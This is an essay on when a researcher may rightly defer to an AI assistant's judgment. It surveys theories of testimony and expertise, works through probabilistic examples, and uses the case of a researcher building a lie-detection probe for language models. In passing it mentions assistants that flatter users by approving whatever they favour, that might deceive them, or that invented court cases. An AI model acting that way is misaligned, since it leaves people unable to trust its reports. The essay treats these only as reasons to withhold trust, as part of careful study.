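# When a researcher is justified in deferring to an AI assistant's judgment

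## What deference is, and what a researcher asks an assistant to judge

Researchers take much of what they believe from other people, including textbook writers, colleagues and the authors they cite. They now take some of it from AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models that answer questions in ordinary prose and can read a proof or a codebase on request. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, covers the question of when a researcher may accept such an answer, particularly in its work on testimony and expertise. Philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas for human speakers, well before AI assistants could check a proof.

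In this literature, testimony means learning that something is so by being told it. Statements in court count, but so do a railway timetable and a remark over lunch. Whether a machine can testify in the full sense is disputed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. A belief is justified when the person holding it has good enough grounds for it, but good grounds can mislead, so a justified belief may still be false.

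To defer is to believe something because another judge says so, without settling the question by assessing the reasons oneself. A student defers to her teacher if she believes a theorem because the teacher says it holds. If she works through the proof and finds it sound, she has learned something from the teacher but has not deferred.

### Five questions about a lie detector

Suppose a researcher works in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. She is building a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer) to estimate whether the model is lying. Over some weeks, she asks an AI assistant five questions.

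1. *Does the proof of this bound hold?* She has an argument that, with 95 percent probability, the probe's error rate on new conversations exceeds its error rate on her test set by no more than a small margin.
2. *Does the code compute what it should?* The code extracts activations, pairs each with a label ("lie" or "honest") and trains the probe. An index that is off by one would pair every activation with the wrong label and raise no error message.
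3. *Does the experiment test the hypothesis?* Her lies all come from a model under instructions to lie, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction.
4. *Is the project worth three months?*
5. *Is it right to conceive of lying as a gap between a model's internal state and its output?*

The answers get harder to check further down the list. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a programmer can run code on a case with a known answer, but nobody can spend the same three months in two different ways and compare the results. The last question differs somewhat from the other four because its answer determines the terms in which the researcher asks them.

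### What deference is not

Much of what she does with the assistant involves no deference. When she reads the probe's accuracy off her own script, she is using a tool. She believes the number because she knows what the script does with the data, and she relies on no one else's judgment. When she has the assistant write the code that loads the data, she is delegating a task, which doesn't by itself commit her to believing anything. But delegation easily becomes deference: if she trains the probe on the loader's output without testing the loader, she has in effect accepted on the assistant's word that the loader works.

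A person can also act on a speaker's word without believing it. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) distinguishes trusting a scientist from relying on one. He says that to trust a scientist's report is to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for it. To rely on it is to assume only that she can report on the basis of good reasons and is trying to. For example, a lost hiker follows directions from a stranger who is unsure of them, then asks the next person he meets. His asking again is a sign that he never quite believed the directions. Similarly, a baseball manager puts hitters in the line-up without believing that they will hit each time, since even the best miss more often than they hit.

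The alignment researcher can rely on the assistant's answer about the project as the hiker does. She gives the project a week because the assistant recommended it, but forms no view on whether it deserves three months. Reliance requires less of the assistant than deference does. Machery requires only reasons that actually indicate the speaker's competence and intention to report well, and a speaker can meet that standard while being wrong fairly often.

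### Why "never defer" is not an available policy

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that nobody can do science while believing only what she has checked herself. His account starts from the principle that a layman B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even if B has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim, lacks the competence to do so, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. Someone who insisted on checking everything herself would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

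Scientists also have to rely on one another, and Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. They were all experimentalists who could not have made the theoretical revisions the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Even a physicist with the skills and lifespan to repeat the work alone would have had no reason to, since one participant expected better techniques to overtake the result within three years. Rolin, in *Trust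 in Science*, draws on a later paper by Hardwig, from 1991, and puts the point more plainly, saying that gathering and analysing evidence often takes more time or money than any individual scientist has.

Machery's distinction is meant to answer this argument. He says collaboration does not require scientists to believe their colleagues, because relying on them is enough. He cites a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral fellow had been making up data. If science required trust, the senior scientist would have to stop working or keep trusting against her better judgment. Instead, he says, she can rely on her collaborators and watch for signs of competence and honesty. This works against the claim that scientists *must believe* one another, but they still depend on one another's work. A scientist who merely relies on a colleague's number still builds on it unchecked, and when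 she publishes a conclusion that needs the number, she asserts more than that the number might be right.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts the interdependence but rejects another part of Hardwig's account. Hardwig maintains that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. Almassi thinks this view leads to paradox and can be dropped without loss. If an assistant's verdict that the code is correct counts as evidence, the researcher can weigh it against other evidence, such as a failed test; otherwise, it is harder to say what weighing the two would mean.

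Hardwig's argument also requires B to have good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry. If A is a human colleague, B can look at A's training and publications or ask other experts, though Hardwig admits this only lengthens the chain of dependence. What would those reasons be for an assistant, and does the researcher need them before she believes it?

### Whether a speaker's word needs backing

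Philosophers of testimony fall into two main camps. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that both consider testimony an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it provides that knowledge.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The global version of the view requires evidence that people in general tend to speak the truth. Gathering that evidence is circular, because checking Alice's reports usually means consulting Bill, and checking Bill's means consulting someone else. The global version also treats all subjects alike, though most people are reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics. The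 local version requires only evidence about this speaker, on this sort of subject, on this occasion. Its critics reply that even this is too much. A traveller who gets directions to her hotel from a passer-by seems justified in believing them, though she knows almost nothing about him, and a three-year-old can surely learn things from her parents without evidence of their past accuracy.

Anti-reductionists (also called non-reductionists), following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled by default to believe what she is told. Under Tyler Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept as true whatever is presented as true and is intelligible to her, unless she has stronger reasons not to. The traveller and the child are therefore justified in believing what they are told. The usual objection is that the principle permits gullibility, since it seems to allow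 belief in any anonymous blogger one has no particular reason to doubt. If it applied directly to an AI assistant, the alignment researcher could believe every intelligible answer until something went visibly wrong.

Whether it does so depends on how the default treats an unfamiliar kind of speaker. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey devised a relevant case. Sam, walking in a forest, sees an alien drop a book. It appears to be a diary in English, and it reports that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam has no evidence against the report, yet believing it seems irrational. For all he knows, aliens customarily deceive, or their "diaries" are a kind of science fiction. Lackey concludes that hearers need positive reasons to believe a report.

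Perrine defends the default in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. He argues that an adult like Sam knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong. With human speakers, Sam may dismiss the strange ones because long experience has taught him how rarely they occur. He knows he has no such experience with aliens, so he ought to doubt what the diary says, and that doubt cancels the entitlement. If Sam had found the diary without learning who wrote it, or had been four years old, Perrine would say that he knew about the tigers. On this account the default still holds, but it gives an informed adult very little reason to trust a source that she knows to be new.

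An AI assistant is less foreign than Sam's alien, since it learned from human writing and people have used such systems for several years. But some of the experience that lets readers trust human authors does not apply to it. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives style as an example. A person who writes fluently about a technical subject usually knows something of its substance, so readers treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, but a language model can write fluently without that knowledge. He adds that a single reliability figure would not help, because accuracy varies with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Magnus bases his low opinion of chatbots' abilities on the systems of 2023, including the one that gave two lawyers court cases that did not exist. His observations about cues such as fluency are less dated, because they concern what a reader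 can infer from the surface of an answer.

If a researcher has seen an assistant's verdicts on proofs borne out many times, the assistant is no longer new to her on that kind of question, and she has what Sam lacked. On Perrine's version of the default, she then needs experience with this assistant on this kind of question, which is much the same thing a local reductionist would have required from the start.

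Some philosophers, called testimonial reliabilists, hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the processes that produce it, whether or not the hearer can vouch for them. On this view, a researcher could be justified in believing a reliable assistant without having evidence that it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that one highway is jammed. Umar, who is unreliable, tells you that another is clear, and you have no reason to trust one over the other. It would be odd if you were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. It would be just as odd if they were two AI assistants. Even if reliabilists are right about justification, a researcher can't use an assistant's reliability to decide which one to believe if she has no evidence of it.

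### How a justification is lost

Both camps agree that a hearer can lose her justification. A defeater is information that removes this justification, which it can do in two ways.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. Suppose the assistant tells the researcher that the proof of her bound holds. She then runs simulations that meet all the theorem's assumptions, and the probe's error exceeds the bound in a third of them, although the theorem allows this in only one in twenty. She now has a reason to think the bound is false, no matter who vouched for the proof.

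An undercutting defeater discredits the source and leaves the claim as likely as it was before anyone vouched for it. Suppose instead she finds that the file she uploaded was cut off before the last lemma, so the assistant never had the full proof it approved. The bound may well be true, but the assistant's approval is no longer a reason to think so.

A defeater counts whether or not the researcher notices it. Lackey's definition, which Perrine quotes, includes doubts that a person *ought* to have, given the evidence available to her. If the upload log is open on the researcher's screen and she never looks at it, she loses her justification even though she is still confident.

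Hardwig lists several grounds on which a layman may rationally refuse to defer, such as that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for peers or is giving in to pressure from the field. These are all undercutting defeaters. He observes that they matter more when a layman is talking to an expert than among equals, because an equal can test the argument and need not care much about the motives behind it. Similarly, they matter more for those of the five questions whose answers the researcher is less able to check. If the assistant tends to approve whatever its user seems to favour, that does limited harm when it judges a proof she can go through herself. But the same tendency would take away most of the value of its judgment on whether the project is worth three months, because she has little means of checking that answer.

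Suppose, finally, that she has good evidence that the assistant is reliable on the question at hand and knows of no defeater. There are four competing views of how its verdict should affect her own opinion. On the first, the verdict replaces her own reasons for and against the claim if the assistant is a sufficiently better judge than she is. On the second, she adds the verdict to those reasons and weighs everything together. On the third, she treats the assistant as an instrument and believes it only as far as tests of its accuracy warrant. On the fourth, she should not accept a conclusion in her own research until she understands why it is true, however reliable its source.

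## Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own or be added to it?

The alignment researcher checks the proof of her bound and concludes that it holds. She then gives it to the assistant, which answers that the third lemma fails. She has good evidence that the assistant makes fewer mistakes than she does on proofs of this kind. That makes it an epistemic authority for her, meaning that it is in a substantially better position than she is to judge the subject, whether or not it is an expert by general standards. Preemption is the view that the assistant's verdict now replaces her own reasons, while the total evidence view is that she should weigh the verdict and her reasons together.

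### The case for replacement

Preemption began as a thesis about practical authority, the kind that tells people what to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects act on reasons they already have. A swimmer has reason to avoid drowning, and she is more likely to avoid it by obeying the lifeguard's red flag than by judging the waves herself. If she weighed the flag against how calm the water looks, she would lose some of the benefit, because the lifeguard has already looked at the water and knows more about currents.

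Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the same structure to belief. If an authority believes something, that gives me a reason to believe it which replaces my other reasons. I am justified in deferring this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. In a second version, the test is whether the belief would survive my own later reflection. Her larger aim is to show that belief on authority, including religious authority, is compatible with thinking for oneself. Her account doesn't require the authority to be a person. According to a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an object or even a strategy can stand in for someone who is trying to reach the truth.

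Raz and Zagzebski both support preemption with the track-record argument. Suppose the assistant is right about 90 percent of proofs and the researcher about 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. Over a hundred proofs they will disagree about 34 times. The assistant will be right in 27 of those cases and the researcher in 7. If she always accepts the assistant's answer, she gets 90 proofs right. If she sticks to her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. The larger the share of disagreements in which she does this, the fewer proofs she gets right, so she matches the assistant's record only if she accepts its answer every time.

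The argument shows that replacement works, but not why a layperson's own reasons should count for nothing. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann explain this in *Epistemic Authority* using the idea of an undercutting defeater. On their account, the authority's belief gives the layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence, and has done it better, so she should not rely on that evidence directly. They call this source-sensitive defeat because it counts against one particular source of belief, here her own handling of the evidence.

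In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann illustrates the argument with a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. If she adds that experience to Einstein's verdict, her confidence will end up at least slightly different from his. But Einstein knew about everyday experience and was better at judging what it shows. Any departure from his view is therefore most likely a mistake, because she has counted the same evidence twice, used evidence he knew to be irrelevant, or weighed it badly. So she should leave her experience out. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees red widgets and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Looking again wouldn't help, since the widgets would look red under that lamp whatever their colour.

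Grundmann's argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. He considers these conditions normal when a layperson consults an expert. They are less common in research, where the person asking often has unpublished data and equally competent people can read the same results differently.

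The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends deference much further in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, his principle of epistemic deference holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. This applies Zagzebski's condition to every subject, with all of humanity as the layperson. The principle is only a heuristic, and it assumes that the system is superintelligent. A researcher deciding whether to believe a particular system about a particular lemma first has to establish that it judges lemmas better than she does. She also has to establish that it reports what it believes, because its accurate beliefs don't help her if it deceives her.

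### The case for weighing everything

Critics of preemption often use the example of a doctor who has always given good advice but today tells her patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Jennifer Lackey argues that preemption leaves the patient unable to refuse. If the doctor's verdict has replaced all his own reasons about medicine, he has no way to recognise that the advice is absurd. Lackey thinks he should instead treat expert testimony as one piece of evidence, usually a strong one, and weigh it with everything else he knows.

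Zagzebski replies that the patient can withdraw his judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann is on her side but thinks this reply fails, because once the doctor's authority has taken away all of a reason's weight, the patient can't use that reason to reject the authority. He lets the patient use only reasons from outside the doctor's field, such as that no other doctor prescribes such doses or that the advice contradicts itself. Grundmann doesn't think absurdity alone is enough to reject the doctor's authority, since true statements can sound absurd. For example, if a rope lies tight around the Earth's equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be close to nothing. A researcher who rejected every startling answer from her assistant would also reject the ones she could learn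 most from.

Lackey also replies to the track-record argument. A layperson who defers except when she is certain that the expert is wrong might do better than the expert, depending on how well her certainty tracks the truth. Say the researcher is right on 95 percent of proofs in her own specialty, which make up a fifth of the total, and on about 64 percent of the rest, which still averages to 70 percent. If she keeps her own answer in her specialty and takes the assistant's elsewhere, she will be right 91 percent of the time, a point better than the assistant. A defender of preemption can say that the assistant was never an authority for her within her specialty, because she is the better judge there. That seems correct, but it makes the view much harder to apply, because she has to know who is better on this kind of proof and can't learn that from an average over all proofs.

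Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), considers cases where the layperson and the authority already agree. Under preemption, a student who has worked out a theorem correctly should discard her own reasons once she hears that her teacher believes it too. Her belief then rests only on the teacher's word, and if she later discovers that the teacher was guessing, she has no grounds left. Katherine Dormandy similarly objects that preemption detaches people from the proper basis of their beliefs. Jäger's main concern is that the student loses understanding, which matters to her for reasons other than accuracy.

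A researcher who cares only about accuracy still has a reason to give her own opinion some weight, because she may have picked the wrong authority. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that not even a perfect adviser deserves absolute trust, since nobody should be certain of her own ability to identify good advisers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, supports the total evidence view by citing a formal model by Bokros that turns this doubt into a weighted average. Suppose the researcher is 95 percent sure that the assistant is the better judge of a claim, and the assistant puts the claim at 90 percent where she would have put it at 30. Her new confidence should be 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30, or 87 percent. Her own opinion counts, as the total evidence view requires, but it changes the result by only three points, so the two views lead to nearly the same belief when the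 better judge is easy to identify.

Grundmann similarly concedes in a footnote that if a layperson has only weak evidence that someone is an expert, the expert's verdict only partially defeats her own reasons. Those reasons keep some of their weight, so in such a case she weighs them alongside the verdict rather than replacing them with it.

### What a second reading is worth

The weighted average accounts for doubt about who is the better judge. But the researcher's opinion is also worth keeping because two readers of the same proof can catch each other's mistakes, and the average does not account for this. If the assistant is 90 percent confident in a proof and the researcher is 70 percent confident, no average of the two can exceed 90 percent, yet their agreement may well justify more confidence than either has alone.

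Suppose that a proof is equally likely to hold or fail before anyone reads it, and that the researcher and the assistant make their errors independently. A verdict's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, for the assistant and 70/30, or 7/3, for the researcher.

The assistant says that the proof fails, which raises the odds of failure from even to 9 to 1. The researcher thinks that the proof holds, so her verdict divides those odds by 7/3. The result is 27 to 7, or a 79 percent chance that the assistant is right. If she had also found the proof faulty, her verdict would have multiplied the odds by 7/3, giving 21 to 1, or a 95 percent chance that they were both right.

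A researcher who follows preemption will be 90 percent confident whether or not the two verdicts agree. Her confidence will be right on average, because the 66 agreements at 95 percent and the 34 disagreements at 79 percent average out to 90. But she will be somewhat underconfident when the verdicts agree, about two-thirds of the time, and overconfident when they disagree. On the Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy that averages the squared gap between confidence and truth, she scores 0.090, against 0.084 for someone who uses both verdicts (lower is better).

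So the track-record argument is correct about which answer to accept. When the prior odds are even, the assistant's answer is still the more probable one after a single, less reliable judge disagrees. But the argument doesn't show that the researcher should ignore her own reading when deciding how confident to be, and this often matters. At 95 percent confidence she might reasonably move on, but at 79 percent the assistant is wrong about one time in five, and she would do well to go back to the third lemma.

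Several dissenters can together overturn the assistant's verdict. If a colleague with the researcher's 70 percent record also thinks the proof holds, the probability that the assistant is right falls to 62 percent. If a second such colleague agrees with them, it falls to 41 percent, so the proof is more likely to hold than to fail. Each of the three is much less reliable than the assistant, but when three such judges independently give the same answer, they are right about 93 percent of the time.

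All of this assumes that the judges err independently. If two colleagues learned the same false lemma from the same textbook as the researcher, and always answer as she does, their agreement adds nothing to her dissent, and the probability that the assistant is right stays at 79 percent. Elga likewise says that when counting the opinions of one's equals, it matters how independently they reached them.

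The researcher and the assistant can also share errors. Both may have learned the same mistake from the literature, or the assistant may have picked up her view from how she worded the question. The table keeps their individual accuracy at 90 and 70 percent and changes only how often they are wrong about the same proof.

| Proofs in 100 on which both are wrong | Chance that the answer is right when they agree | Chance that the assistant is right when they disagree |
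|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 6 | 92% | 86% |
| 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 (she errs whenever it does) | 87.5% | 100% |

As their errors overlap more, her agreement and her dissent both become less informative. When the overlap reaches 7.5, her opinion gives her no information about whether the assistant is right, because she agrees with it three times out of four whether it is right or wrong. Preemption is exactly right in this case. Beyond that point, her opinion becomes informative again but in the opposite direction, so her agreement should make her slightly more suspicious of the assistant's answer.

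Grundmann's comparison with the red lamp holds only when the researcher's own judgment adds no information. The widgets look red under the lamp whether or not they are red, so their appearance is no evidence of their color. But if the researcher's errors are independent of the assistant's, she is still more likely to approve a sound proof than a faulty one, whatever the assistant has said. Adding her verdict to the assistant's doesn't count the same evidence twice, because her reading is a second chance to notice a slip. Grundmann answers the worry that an expert may have slipped by saying that a layperson would need some independent sign of it. Sara, who knows no physics, has no such sign, but a researcher who judges 70 percent of proofs correctly has one in her own reading, as long as it doesn't go wrong on the same proofs as the assistant's.

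### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange applies both views to AI. He accepts Rico Hauswald's proposal that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, and defines AI preemptionism as the view that a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons. He says the position has some appeal because these systems can be more accurate than people in narrow fields and don't get tired. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

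The first objection to preemption is that authorities overlook things. Users who have often seen a system succeed may assume it has already considered whatever they know, so they may be slower to catch its omissions than a human expert's. The second objection, from Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Lange argues that an automated system can shape what its users see without their noticing, and that it gives fewer signs of going wrong, such as hesitation, than a person does. The last objection is that preemption takes away a person's own basis for belief. A human expert can usually supply reasons to replace it, but a system that returns only a diagnosis cannot. Lange is thinking mostly of systems like medical image classifiers. An assistant that explains why a lemma fails does offer a replacement, though the explanation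 is useful only if the researcher can tell whether it is any good.

In place of preemption he proposes a total evidence view, on which an output is a "contributory reason" to integrate with the user's own. His rule tells her to withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- *Domain mismatch*: the claim lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability*: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
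- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

The researcher could use the list as it stands. If people have tested the assistant on proofs in algebra, its verdict on a statistical bound may fall under domain mismatch. If the assistant saw only the code, her knowledge that all the lies in her dataset came from a model instructed to lie is novel evidence. She has to be more careful with undermined reliability, because she can't count each disagreement as the assistant's error. Elga points out that it would be absurd to conclude that one is better than an adviser simply by noting disagreements and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. The researcher needs to check the assistant against cases that she or someone else has settled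 by other means.

This rule and preemption with defeaters largely agree on when to stop deferring. Defenders of preemption already limit authority to a domain, and they too would stop deferring to a judge who turned out to be biased. Constantin and Grundmann recommend suspending belief when authorities conflict, and Grundmann's condition about evidence the expert lacks serves the same purpose as Lange's fourth ground. Augusto Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a restricted form of preemption and also allows rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

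Lange's definition and his rule can give different answers when none of the four grounds for withholding deference applies. In the case of the disputed lemma, the assistant has a validated record on such proofs and shows no bias. The researcher is not a comparably reliable authority, and she has read the same pages as the assistant, so she has no novel evidence. Under the rule, she should therefore defer. If that means adopting the assistant's 90 percent, the rule gives the same answer as preemption. If the output is only a contributory reason, as in the definition, her own reading still counts and she should stop at 79 percent. Lange writes that users should by default "strongly defer", which doesn't settle which of these he means. To be a genuine total evidence view, the rule needs a further clause under which her own considered dissent lowers her confidence even when it gives her no ground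 for withholding deference.

The three dissenters expose another gap. Each is less reliable than the assistant, so on a literal reading none of them triggers the third ground, even though together they make the assistant's answer more likely wrong than right. Counting a group as an authority would easily close this gap, since three independent judges who are right 93 percent of the time when they agree are surely comparable to an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time.

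Lange claims that his view has some practical advantages. Users who must watch for defeaters maintain the skills to spot them, and the view gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. It also explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. Some of these benefits would also follow from preemption with defeaters, since it too requires people to notice when a defeater arises. Lange adds that few current systems qualify as authorities. At a minimum, he requires sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to detect defeaters. Narrow medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come close to meeting these requirements. A researcher using a general-purpose assistant would have to establish separately for proofs, code and experimental design that it meets them.

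### Copying an expert's confidence

An assistant can give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and philosophers have tried to say exactly how a person's probabilities should respond to an expert's.

The simplest rule is to match them. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60 percent, then his is too, and the same goes for any other number and any other claim about the weather. In symbols, where H is the claim,

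P(H | the forecaster's probability for H is *x*) = *x*.

Someone who follows this rule assumes that the forecaster has all his information about the weather and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two corresponding kinds of expert. A *database expert* deserves deference because she has more information, and an *analyst expert* because she is especially good at judging how one fact bears on another. Elga's drunk forecaster has all the weather data but can't think straight, so she is a database expert but no longer useful as an analyst.

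An assistant may be a database expert without being an expert analyst, or the reverse. When a researcher asks whether anyone has already proved a similar bound, the assistant is valuable mainly as a database expert. When both have the whole proof in front of them, it can be better than her only as an analyst. When she asks about her own experiment, she may have the better database, because she knows how she collected the conversations, which samples she threw out and what went wrong, while the assistant has only the information she has given it.

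Elga's next case shows what to do when an expert lacks something one knows. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, but Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't copy her 5 percent, and he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating an adviser as a *guru*. If P′ is the adviser's probability function and X is his extra information, the rule is

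P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

Under this approach, the person's extra information counts, as the total evidence view requires. But the adviser does all the evaluating, and the person's own opinion about what the information shows carries no weight, as under preemption.

The rule is often hard to follow with a human expert. A patient who knows something his doctor doesn't may have no idea how it would change her diagnosis. But a researcher can often just add the missing fact to her question and ask an assistant again, as Lange suggests. If the assistant was 90 percent confident that her experiment tests the hypothesis, and drops to 40 percent when it learns where the lies came from, then 40 percent is the conditional opinion that Elga's rule requires. She should add the fact without hinting at the answer she hopes for, or she may create the shared errors that make agreement worthless.

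Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely appropriate. If his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Treating someone as an expert without limit means committing in advance to believe whatever she says, and hardly anyone warrants that much trust.

### Letting the expert decide

Matching also fails when the expert doubts itself. Philosophers call an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. Most sensible experts are modest, and an assistant that says "I may be misjudging this" at least sounds modest. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is a problem. Suppose the expert's opinions are either set A or set B, and set A includes only 70 percent confidence that A is the expert's set. If you learn that the expert's set is A and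 match every opinion in it, you must be only 70 percent confident of what you have just learned.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it also learned what its current opinions are. This removes the contradiction, but the new rule is far too permissive. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 20 percent. Learning the expert's opinions would reveal to both of you which possibility is true, so you would agree and satisfy the repaired rule. Yet if you let the expert bet for you on which possibility was true, you would lose every time, because it always favors the false one.

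Starting from that failure, Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made using the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney to pursue your goals. For example, someone might think two possibilities equally likely, while an expert will put 90 percent on the first if it is true and 80 percent on the second if that is true. She should hand her decisions to the expert because, although it is modest, it is closer to the truth than she is in either case.

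They then prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call *total trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold *t*,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is at least *t*.

If you learn that the expert expects the probe's error rate to be 12 percent or more, for instance, you must then expect it to be 12 percent or more too, though you don't have to arrive at the same number. For one half of the proof, suppose total trust fails, so that for some X, in the cases where the expert's estimate is at least 10, you expect X to be worth only 8. If the choice is between X and a sure payment of just under 10, the expert will take X in exactly those cases, and you expect to lose nearly 2 each time. You would therefore do better to take the sure payment yourself than to let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues also show that total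 trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Trust of this kind can be limited to particular questions. You might let a forecaster make any decision that depends on tomorrow's weather, but not decide whether to throw out last week's bananas. When trust is limited in this way, it doesn't always require matching the expert's probabilities, even if the expert has no self-doubt. Suppose the assistant always gives a probability of either 90 or 10 percent, and the answer it favors is right 95 percent of the time. A researcher with no opinion of her own should prefer its probabilities to hers, but when it gives 90 percent, she should believe 95.

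However, letting an expert decide requires more than thinking it is more accurate on average. Suppose the researcher is now 70 percent confident that her code has a bug. The assistant will put the probability at either 90 percent or 10 percent, with the same 90 percent record and independent errors as before. A thorough check would certainly find the bug but take her 15 hours, while she would lose 100 hours if a bug went undetected.

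If she decides for herself, she will run the check, which takes 15 hours. If the assistant decides, it will skip the check whenever it estimates a 10 percent chance of a bug, because the expected loss is then only 10 hours. It will estimate 90 percent, and so order the check, about two thirds of the time, which takes 9.9 hours on average. But 7 percent of the time it will miss a bug, which adds another 7 hours on average. She would therefore lose 16.9 hours on average by letting the assistant decide, so she should decide for herself, even though the assistant is a far better judge of code. If the check took 50 hours, she should let the assistant decide, since she would then lose 40 hours on average instead of 50.

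In the first case, the assistant's 10 percent estimate fails to account for her suspicion. Combining the two gives a 21 percent chance of a bug, which is enough to justify a 15-hour check. She could also tell the assistant why she is suspicious, ask again, and let it decide if it weighs her reasons properly.

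## Is an AI assistant an expert witness or an instrument?

Suppose the assistant tells the alignment researcher that her code has no bugs, and a month later she finds one. If a colleague had told her this, she could ask him whether he had really read the code. He would owe her an answer, and knowing he might have to give one would have been a reason to read carefully. She couldn't hold a thermometer to account for a wrong reading, but she could test whether it read zero in melting ice and find out over what range she could still use it.

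People believe a witness partly because they think she is honest and because she has to answer for what she says. They believe an instrument because someone has compared its readings with known values and found the conditions in which it fails. An AI assistant talks like a witness, but a company builds, tests and replaces it like an instrument. So the researcher has to decide whether to treat a sentence such as "I checked every index" as a witness's assurance, which is a further reason to believe the verdict, or as one more output from an instrument, which supports the verdict only if the assistant produces it more often when its verdicts are right.

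### Whether a speaker needs beliefs

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes Hauswald's starting puzzle. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. Knowing something requires believing it, so if language models have no beliefs, they can't be authorities, however often they are right. Yet people consult them much as novices consult experts. Hauswald considers denying that models are authorities and granting that they have beliefs, but chooses to change the definition of authority instead. On his functional account, a user defers to a model when she treats its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the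 truth.

Jennifer Lackey describes a case that supports dropping the belief requirement even for human speakers. A brain injury makes Bertha believe that the deer she sees are horses, but it also makes her report them as deer, so her reports are accurate. Her neighbour can learn from her that there is a deer nearby, even though she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's statements, so the statements have to be reliable, rather than the speaker's beliefs. As with the alien's diary, she would still want the hearer to have positive reasons for believing the statements.

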